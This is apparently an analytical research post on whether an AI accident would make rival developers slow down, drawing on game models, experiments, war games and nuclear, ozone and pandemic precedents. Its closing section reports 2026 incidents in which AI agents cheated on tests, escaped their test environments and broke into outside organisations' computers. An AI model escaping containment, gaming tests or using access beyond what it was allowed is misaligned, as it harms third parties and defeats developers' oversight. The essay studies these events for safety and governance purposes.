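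Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. But he offered no proof, and the United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union did publicly demonstrate its ability to launch a satellite with Sputnik, but this also spurred on the United States, which turned out to be only four months behind. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race.

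These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. The Soviet boast also differs from a warning because it was about strength rather than danger. The closest parallel is that either kind of claim, if unproved, can frighten a rival without producing the response the speaker wanted.

Their account of nuclear research also suggests that openness may not last. While nobody knew whether an atomic bomb was feasible, scientists in several countries published important results on fission. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, as success seemed more likely. If AI developers behave similarly, they may report accidents freely while AGI seems distant and become more secretive as it approaches, when the accidents would matter more.

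States also have less incentive to invest in safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. In the example above, where the states are bitter enemies and neither knows its capability, safety investment can fall by 45% if both states' choices affect the risk equally, because each state pays for all of its own safety investment but controls only half of the risk. States in the model cannot choose what to reveal, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work.

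### The incentive not to look

So far developers have come across their evidence by accident. They can also search for it, by reading old logs or testing a model for dangerous behaviour, and a developer that never searches has no evidence to hide.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose fault has a severity between 0 and 1, can secretly investigate how severe the fault is. If observers expect no developer to investigate, they assume a silent developer's fault has a severity of 0.5. A developer that investigates in secret will then publish if the severity is below 0.5 and stay silent otherwise, which improves its reputation by 0.125 on average. If observers expect every developer to investigate, they assume a silent developer's fault has a severity of 1, and a developer that investigates and publishes gains 0.5 on average.

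So if looking costs between 0.125 and 0.5, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone looks and everything comes out, and another in which nobody looks, rivals have no reason to read silence as concealment, and the faults stay undiscovered. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a related case, in which a sender learns in secret and can misreport only within limits. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the sender discovered. But a sceptical rival cannot learn about a fault that the developer never looked for.

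Punishing concealment leads developers to disclose more of the faults they find, but it can make them even less willing to look. Suppose that observers expect nobody to look, and that hiding a known fault brings an expected penalty of 0.3. A developer that looks will now publish faults with severity up to 0.8, so its gain from looking falls from 0.125 to 0.02. If a reporting law forced it to publish everything it found, the gain would be zero, and it would not look if looking took any effort or money. Requiring developers to look as well would avoid this problem.

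The effect of liability depends on what triggers it. If a developer must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the fault, it has a reason to look for faults, because repairing them would save it money. If it pays more when a court finds that it knew, an internal report could be used as evidence against it, and its lawyers may advise against writing one. If it pays for disclosing late, it has a reason to publish what it already knows, which may be why company managers reveal so much bad news. Tan thinks an accident severe enough to bring in new liability could slow the race, but a developer has a reason to hide such an accident.

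Official investigations have similar effects. An investigator who can demand the logs makes a severe accident harder to hide, and can tell rivals what caused it so that they don't have to trust the developer's account. But staff who expect their messages to become evidence may write down fewer of their doubts, and a developer may delete its logs sooner.

Apart from reputation, developers still have a reason to look for faults in their systems, because a catastrophe would harm them too. In the two-developer game, a developer that found and repaired a fault in its own system could avoid part of an expected loss of up to 16. This reason is stronger for developers that already think danger is likely, so those least worried about catastrophe are also the least likely to find evidence that would change their minds.

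## What do experiments and war games show?

The argument so far has mostly been about what developers would do if they weighed their payoffs carefully. Researchers have tested parts of it by paying people to play games in which a group can lose nearly everything. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a well-known example, the collective-risk game.

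Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. The players know this probability from the start.

The threshold belief in this game is a 50% chance of loss. A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if everyone else does the same. A player who gives nothing causes the group to miss the target and risks losing the full €40. That choice pays more on average only if the chance of loss is below 50%. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, because no player can raise €120 alone.

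According to the summary in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, most groups missed the target. Only about half reached it even when the chance of loss was 90%. Theory predicts failure when the chance is 10%, but at 90% every group had a strong reason to succeed, since players who gave nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. These groups had already accepted that the danger was high, which is the belief an accident would have to create among AI competitors, and about half still failed to cooperate.

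Talking may help. Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues later let players propose a group target and make nonbinding pledges about their own contributions, and every group with a known target reached it. Different people played the original game, so the comparison is only rough.

### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay. AI developers face the second kind of uncertainty, because they do not know how much they would have to slow down to avoid a catastrophe.

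*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2014. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid all ten players €0.05 each. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Ten groups played under each of five conditions, which differed only in what the players knew about the number of chips required.

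This knowledge probably mattered so much because a narrower range can make an extra chip worth its price. If the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, which is less than an expensive chip costs. If the range is only 145 to 155, the same chip lowers the chance by about 10 percentage points, so it is worth buying once the group is close.

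| Chips required | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip, near the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the range narrows to about 16 chips, and the results changed between ranges of 20 and 10 chips. An AI accident might therefore convince every developer that the technology is dangerous and still not lead them to slow down, if each thinks its own restraint would barely change the outcome. Evidence about where the danger begins, such as the capability level at which a safeguard stops working, could be more useful than evidence that a catastrophe would be terrible.

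### A warning halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the range from the start and chose only once. Hurlstone and colleagues came closer to a warning shot because they changed what players knew while the game was under way. They recruited 240 people, mostly young adults, from the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. The rules resembled Milinski's. Each player started with $40, the game lasted ten rounds, and players lost 90% of any remaining money if their group missed the target. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6.

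One set of groups knew that the target was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of round 6, some of the groups that had been given the range unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed.

| What players knew about the target | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
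| $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning raised contributions, which jumped in round 6 and were significantly higher over the second half of the game than in groups that received no warning. The vaguer warning had no significant effect. So players who have settled into one pattern can move to another if the warning is precise enough.

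The evidence that the warning prevented disasters is weaker. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 61% and 42% could easily be due to chance. Groups with the precise warning also tended to aim for $120, the middle of the range. An extra $2 from each player would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

An AI accident would rarely provide such good information. The experimenters gave players the warning for free, and players had no reason to suspect that a rival had exaggerated it. The warning also left the expected target at $120. Hurlstone and colleagues note that nobody has tested a warning that the threshold is closer than people thought, which might make groups act urgently or give up. They also did not test whether players who expected a warning would contribute less beforehand, but they suggest that expecting one could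 encourage wishful thinking. Expecting an accident could similarly encourage AI developers to race.

### Does it help if everyone sees the same news?

Everyone in Hurlstone's groups saw the warning together, so the experiment cannot show whether it mattered that the warning was public. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared public with private information in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Their participants chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the exact state of the world, and in others each person received a private estimate of it with a small error.

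In both kinds of session, most people took the risky option whenever the state looked favourable enough. They took it somewhat more readily when information was public. Their behaviour was still fairly predictable then, although in theory public information allows several equilibria. If the same held for AI, a public investigation of an accident would make joint restraint a little easier without making the outcome unpredictable. But these participants had no history of rivalry, and none gained by racing ahead while the others held back.

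### How people play an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added that rivalry. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each person to run a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

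Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%, a statistically significant difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned to compare only 60% with 90%, and they found no difference between those two. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played.

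This result may reflect the payoffs rather than indifference to greater danger among people in a race, because a little unsafe development was almost equally attractive under both conditions. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright, with a setback risk of only 10% even at the highest maximum. The expected payoff from that choice is 99 at the highest maximum and 103 at a maximum of 60%.

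The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both competitors. The experiment therefore tests whether private risk deters people from racing, but not whether fear of a shared catastrophe does.

Participants did seem to respond to their rivals. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 70% chance. This association was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in a supplementary analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, so it may partly reflect pairs in which both players were bold.

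The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again after choosing it once. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

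If people do copy their rivals, what the leading firms do just after an accident could matter a great deal. If one firm visibly returned to full speed, the others could start racing again too, and visible restraint might spread in the same way.

### Language models as players

Experiments would be much cheaper if language models could replace people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

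GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but it did not play like a typical group of people. Pham and colleagues compared all the games with eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. Most of the other models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

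The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test. If a simulated warning shot made such players slow down, that would be weak evidence of how executives would respond.

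### What war games add

War games put more experienced people in a more realistic setting than experiments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, in four teams representing two states and two technology companies. In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

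Teams chose their actions at the same time and could keep some of them secret. As companies advanced, their AI systems caused problems that governments had to handle, usually several times a session, so players saw many harms short of catastrophe. Governments usually reacted slowly, with policies aimed at the last problem. Sometimes a government acted firmly on safety early on and then turned to other matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that only a warning shot might regain its attention.

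Players often tried to reach an agreement near the end of the game, when both sides could see that advanced AI was close. These hurried negotiations usually failed to satisfy both states. When they produced a deal, one side often broke it, and the session ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. In one example, a company signed a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research was complete, then continued in secret. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

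In the sessions, a state that thought its rival's AI was unsafe sometimes attacked to stop the rival from deploying it, an option that the two-developer game does not include. An accident that convinces one government of the danger could therefore lead to sabotage or war instead of restraint, especially if it happens in the rival's laboratory.

These findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game's rules made companies race ahead unless governments intervened, which partly explains why races were frequent. The broken agreements are more informative, because players chose to break them. But players knew the session was about to end and that they would face no consequences afterward, which made betrayal more tempting than it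 would be for a real government.

### An experiment with an accident in it

None of these studies isolates the effect of an accident that reveals an unknown danger during a race. The laboratory games gave players the probabilities, or a range in which every value was equally likely. The war games included accidents and deep uncertainty, but had no comparison sessions without them.

A direct test could use the two-developer game. Before play, a computer would make the world dangerous with a probability of 20% and benign otherwise, without telling the players which. In the first round, racing would pay more than restraint and could not cause a catastrophe. If either player raced, a small accident would follow 60% of the time in the dangerous state and 20% in the benign one. In the second round, the players would choose again, with the payoffs and the risk of catastrophe from the original table.

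If players put the chance of danger at 20%, racing is the only equilibrium in the second round. An accident is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, so it should raise their estimate to 43%. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium too, and a player has reason to hold back if they see at least a 20% chance that the rival will. Before the second choice, each player would estimate the danger and the chance that the rival would hold back, and would earn more for accurate answers. If players raced after an accident, researchers could use these estimates to tell whether they had failed to update their beliefs, distrusted their rivals, or raced despite updating and trusting them.

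Different pairs would receive different information:

- Some would see the accident on a shared screen.
- In others, the computer would tell each player separately, and neither would know whether the rival had heard.
- Some would have no accident and would simply learn that the probability of danger was 43%.
- Others would read an account of the accident without the 60% and 20% figures, and would have to judge for themselves what it meant.

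Comparing the first two groups would show how much publicity matters. Comparing the first with the third would show whether living through an accident affects people more than getting the same information as a number. The fourth group would most resemble real developers, who could disagree about the likelihood ratio. To test whether expecting a warning encourages racing, researchers could add a risk of catastrophe to the first round and tell only some pairs in advance that smaller accidents were possible.

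The experiment would have to be much larger than Hurlstone's. It would need about 97 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joint restraint from 40% to 60% of pairs. The four groups above would then require nearly 800 people, and more if only the pairs that had an accident counted. Online recruitment makes this feasible, since Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471.

The money at stake would still be tiny compared with the value of an AI company or the cost of a catastrophe. Small stakes could make players careless about disaster, but they also make the prize less tempting, so it is hard to say which way they would bias the result. Longer games might give rivals time to develop habits and grudges. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two collective-risk experiments in Spain, in 2018 and 2020, in which groups played one round a day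 for 28 days. A similar design could place the accident in the second week, after players were used to racing, and follow them for two more weeks to see whether any restraint lasted.

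## What followed accidents and near misses in other fields?

Experimenters can only put small sums at stake, but governments and industries have faced real accidents and near misses. The table compares six that people often cite as precedents for AI. Chernobyl and COVID-19 were themselves disasters, but they also provided evidence about worse ones. IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency and WHO for the World Health Organization.

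| Event | Who could see it | Was the cause agreed? | Did harm cross borders? | What was ready beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Everyone, except for the closest calls | Mostly | No | Test ban talks since 1958 | Hotline after 8 months, partial test ban after 9 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Everyone | Yes | No | A national regulator | US industry body within 9 months, no treaty |
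| Chernobyl, 1986 | Neighbours with instruments, then everyone | Only in part | Yes | The IAEA and its guidelines | Two conventions after 5 months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Scientists, then everyone | Not until after the treaty | Yes | A framework convention | Montreal Protocol after 28 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Everyone | Mostly | Very little | The IAEA and its conventions | Non-binding action plan after 6 months |
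| COVID-19, 2020 | Everyone | No | Yes | The WHO and its regulations | Pandemic agreement after 5 years |

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. The crisis exposed how slowly their leaders communicated. The Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

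The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, so banning those required little trust. Both kept testing underground, and the arms race continued. The Soviet Union went from 4 intercontinental missiles to more than 1,000 by 1970.

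The two governments also responded to only part of the evidence. Americans did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had been armed with tactical nuclear warheads to use against an invasion. The story of a Soviet submarine that came close to firing a nuclear torpedo became widely known only in 2002.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made a similar mistake without causing harm. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors recognised the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

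In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets their owners compare results. The owners had good reason to cooperate, because they mostly served separate regions and so were not competing with one another, and because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and regulators against all of them.

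Other countries sent observers and changed their own training and emergency plans, but they did not negotiate a treaty. No harm had crossed a border, and the United States could correct the failures by itself. The accident still helped later cooperation, because operators around the world copied the American institute when they founded an international association after Chernobyl.

### How Swedish instruments exposed Chernobyl

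A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that Sweden found out after employees leaving its Forsmark nuclear plant set off alarms at the gate monitors. The institute heard about the alarms at about 10 a.m. on 28 April. The employees had just crossed open ground, and radiation inside the reactor buildings was normal. Finland, Denmark and other Swedish sites soon confirmed raised radiation levels.

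At 12.15 p.m., Sweden's defence research institute learned of the suspected release and analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Wind calculations from that morning traced the air back to the western Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. the Swedes had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania much closer to Sweden, was suspected first. According to Time magazine, Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing was wrong, until a television newsreader announced the accident in four sentences at 9 p.m.

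Sweden exposed a civilian accident with an air-sampling network it had designed to verify nuclear test bans. But people also had to look at the readings. Some of the radiation institute's permanent monitoring stations had registered a rise in radiation on 27 April, but the institute began collecting their data systematically only after the alarm at Forsmark.

The instruments showed that a reactor had failed, but not why. In August, Soviet experts told the IAEA that the operators had broken the rules. The agency's safety advisers largely accepted this at first, but in 1992 they put more weight on the reactor's design. Its control rods, which were supposed to shut it down, could briefly increase its power. Soviet engineers had observed this effect at Ignalina in 1983. As in the earlier disclosure games, the party with the records could emphasise the less damaging cause even after it could no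 longer hide the accident.

Rivals that detect an accident may also keep quiet about it. A tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957. The CIA learned of the explosion within a few years but did not tell the public, apparently to protect the American nuclear industry.

An accident confined to an AI company's own computers would give outsiders no evidence like the radioactive cloud Sweden detected after Chernobyl. They would have similar evidence only if the system reached someone else's computers.

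### What the Chernobyl conventions required

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's members adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on emergency aid. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

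Negotiators finished so quickly partly because they based the reporting convention on guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped draft. It also helped that the agency had technical experts whom both sides of the Cold War accepted.

The new duty was narrow. A country had to report a release of radiation only if it was likely to cross a border and matter for another country's safety, and it could ask other governments to keep the details confidential. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred such proposals to the agency's board. The convention did not cover nuclear weapons accidents, although the five nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

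The convention might not have forced an earlier announcement of Chernobyl. The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to realise how large the accident was and that contamination would spread beyond the country. A government could give the same excuse under the convention.

The conventions did not require anyone to build fewer reactors or run them more slowly. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said its members were in no mood to dismantle nuclear power. If an AI accident had a similar result, governments would promise to report serious incidents, but developers would not slow down.

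### The ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs over roughly a decade. The world has since eliminated about 98% of the substances the protocol covers.

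The discovery of the ozone hole probably increased the pressure to act, but the order of events makes its effect on cooperation hard to judge. Negotiations were already under way when the hole was reported. Two months earlier, in March 1985, governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna and asked for a protocol by 1987 if possible. When they signed that protocol, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. Stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible came over the following months, and in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate the main CFCs.

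Incentives also favoured agreement. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and hoped to sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. In the earlier models' terms, this moved the problem from a prisoner's dilemma towards a coordination game.

### One accident, opposite policies

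In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany's government had decided months earlier to keep its reactors running longer. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest ones to close temporarily, and by the end of June parliament had voted to end nuclear power by 2022. In Britain, the chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail the industry, and in July parliament approved a policy that listed eight sites for new plants. The American regulator approved two new reactors in February 2012, the first in more than thirty years.

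These countries had much the same information. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, treated the accident as evidence about how people judge nuclear risk in general, reasoning that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not control the risk, Germany might be underestimating it too. British officials treated it as evidence about where Japan had built its reactors, pointing out that Britain does not have earthquakes and tsunamis of that size. AI developers could disagree in the same way about whether an accident revealed a common danger or one company's mistake.

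Beliefs were only part of the reason Germany changed its policy. It also had a strong anti-nuclear movement, an important state election two weeks after the accident and an earlier plan to close its reactors. Even so, the government reversed its own recent policy within days of the accident, which is good evidence that the accident changed its decision.

Germany could give up nuclear power regardless of what Britain did, because most of the risk from German reactors was in or near Germany. AI developers who share the risk of catastrophe would need to agree on more than Germany and Britain did.

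After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's members endorsed a safety action plan in September 2011, but it did not bind them. In 2015, they turned down a Swiss proposal to add stricter design rules to an existing treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. One reason may be that little harm crossed Japan's borders. Another is that the most obvious gap after Chernobyl, the lack of a duty to report accidents, had already been filled.

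### COVID-19 and the argument that little would change

COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, with deaths in almost every country, but governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. The agreement does not include the United States and gives the WHO no power to enforce it. Governments left important rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens for later. They also disagreed about whether the virus had spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory.

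Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, used the response to COVID-19 to argue against relying on warning shots in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). He recalled advising people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. His test was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or deadly in order to study them. Only a few researchers do the most dangerous work, often with public money, and Soares thought it had little value. He considered AI harder to restrict because it has enormous commercial support and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they would not coordinate on AI after a smaller disaster.

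This argument assumes that a government that fails at an easy task will also fail at a harder one. Kokotajlo replied that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at the easy task and still succeed at the harder one, and that COVID-19 is only one example. Another commenter suggested that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. A third answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread and could put pressure on smaller countries. No one has that kind of power over both the United States and China.

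EA Forum readers of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* questioned whether anyone had made a serious attempt. One asked which campaigns had failed and said that influencing British policy during the pandemic had seemed easy. Another pointed out that governments had acted on the Y2K computer bug, the security of former Soviet weapons and the threat from asteroids. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AGI is harder than any of these, so a government would need to do better than governments ever have.

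The history of gain-of-function research is also more mixed than it seemed in 2022. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, the United States paused funding for some of this research, then lifted the pause three years later. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that by August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it again, although other countries were doing little to coordinate. Small accidents therefore led one government to hold back for a time, but they did not produce an international agreement, the outcome Soares doubted most.

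Other replies to Soares said he was looking at the wrong audience. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a warning shot to work mainly by persuading AI companies to do more safety research. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one happened, he thought it would have an 80% chance of shifting resources towards safety and slowing development, and that this would have a 70% chance of being enough. Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance to at least one warning shot, but only a 0.9% chance that it would then turn a doomed future into a good one. The two men answered slightly different questions and called their numbers rough, but the gap shows how little the historical record constrains such estimates.

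A more recent objection, from 2026, is that all the usual comparisons are misleading. It holds that politicians could wait for a reactor accident because it was unlikely to kill them, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone without warning. Once politicians understand this, the argument goes, they will treat AI like a possible war and act without needing a disaster first. This is a good reason not to assume that governments act only after a disaster. But the argument depends on politicians accepting that AI could kill everyone, which is the claim a warning shot is supposed to support. Personal danger also does not guarantee cooperation between countries, as shown by COVID-19, which put both the British prime minister and the American president in hospital.

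### What seems to help, and how little six cases can prove

The cases suggest that an international agreement is more likely after a crisis when the harm crosses borders, governments agree on the cause, an institution they trust can bring them together, and someone has already worked out a remedy. The agreement must also be in the interest of those who could block it. The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern within countries, where policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

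People may find it especially hard to agree on the cause of an AI accident. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills intensive care patients at many hospitals. One hospital reports a power cut, another blames a software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

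After a disaster, a government may adopt a policy that some people already wanted, even if it doesn't fit the problem. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI accident might similarly help people who already want to ban superintelligence, but it could equally help those who already want a national programme to build it first.

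These conditions are plausible, but six cases are too few to tell which of them matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover only a few. People also judge some of the conditions after they know the outcome. For example, it is easy to say that political interests were aligned once a treaty exists.

The cases are also famous, often because of what followed. Suppose that 10 of 100 serious accidents lead to an agreement, and that people remember 80% of those but only 10% of the others. They will remember 8 accidents that led to an agreement and 9 that did not, so an agreement will seem to follow almost half the time when the true rate is one in ten. A better study would start from a complete list of accidents in several industries and record what each government was planning before each accident.

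Most of these responses had been in preparation for years. The test ban, the ozone treaty and the rules on reporting nuclear accidents all followed earlier drafts or negotiations. The accidents may have made agreement faster or stronger, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### Rivals with a lead to lose

Of these cases, only the Cuban Missile Crisis involved rivals that might have lost a decisive military advantage by stopping weapons development. They agreed to a hotline, which gave neither an advantage, and to a test ban that let them continue testing underground. Reactor operators after Chernobyl and Fukushima were not competing for such an advantage, and the ozone treaty applied to all the main CFC producers. COVID-19 set off a race for vaccines, in which wealthy countries bought far more than their share of the early doses.

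A less famous accident more closely resembles an AI accident at a secretive rival. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons but was secretly developing them. It blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The weapons programme continued, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

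Advanced AI would probably be harder to give up than most of the things governments have banned. One commenter on Soares's post recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Yudkowsky, quoted in the EA Forum discussion of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, said that a nuclear bomb does not earn its owner more money as it becomes more powerful, while AI might, up to an unknown point at which it causes a catastrophe.

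Rivals can agree about a danger and still be unable to stop, as the first attempt to control nuclear weapons shows. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to eliminate atomic bombs. In 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority and inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own program while its rival still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could check on the Soviet Union. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

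## What did the AI accidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and the world. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had said that their own models had broken into real organisations during security tests, and Australia's prime minister had announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Unlike most of the historical accidents, these involved rivals with a lead to lose, so they come closer to testing whether a warning shot brings restraint.

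*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the main cases. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates when OpenAI discovered its part in the first case.

| Accident | When it happened | When the developer knew | How the public found out | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Agents cheating on a test, with weak isolation and monitoring |
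| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 24 September | The prime minister announced it on 24 September | Models "took actions we did not intend" |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | A testing partner's mistake and reckless models |
| Meta model at another company | By early August | By 5 August | Meta announced it on 5 August | A misconfigured test |
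| Google model at three companies | May | By 18 September | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked | The model guessed or found passwords during a test |

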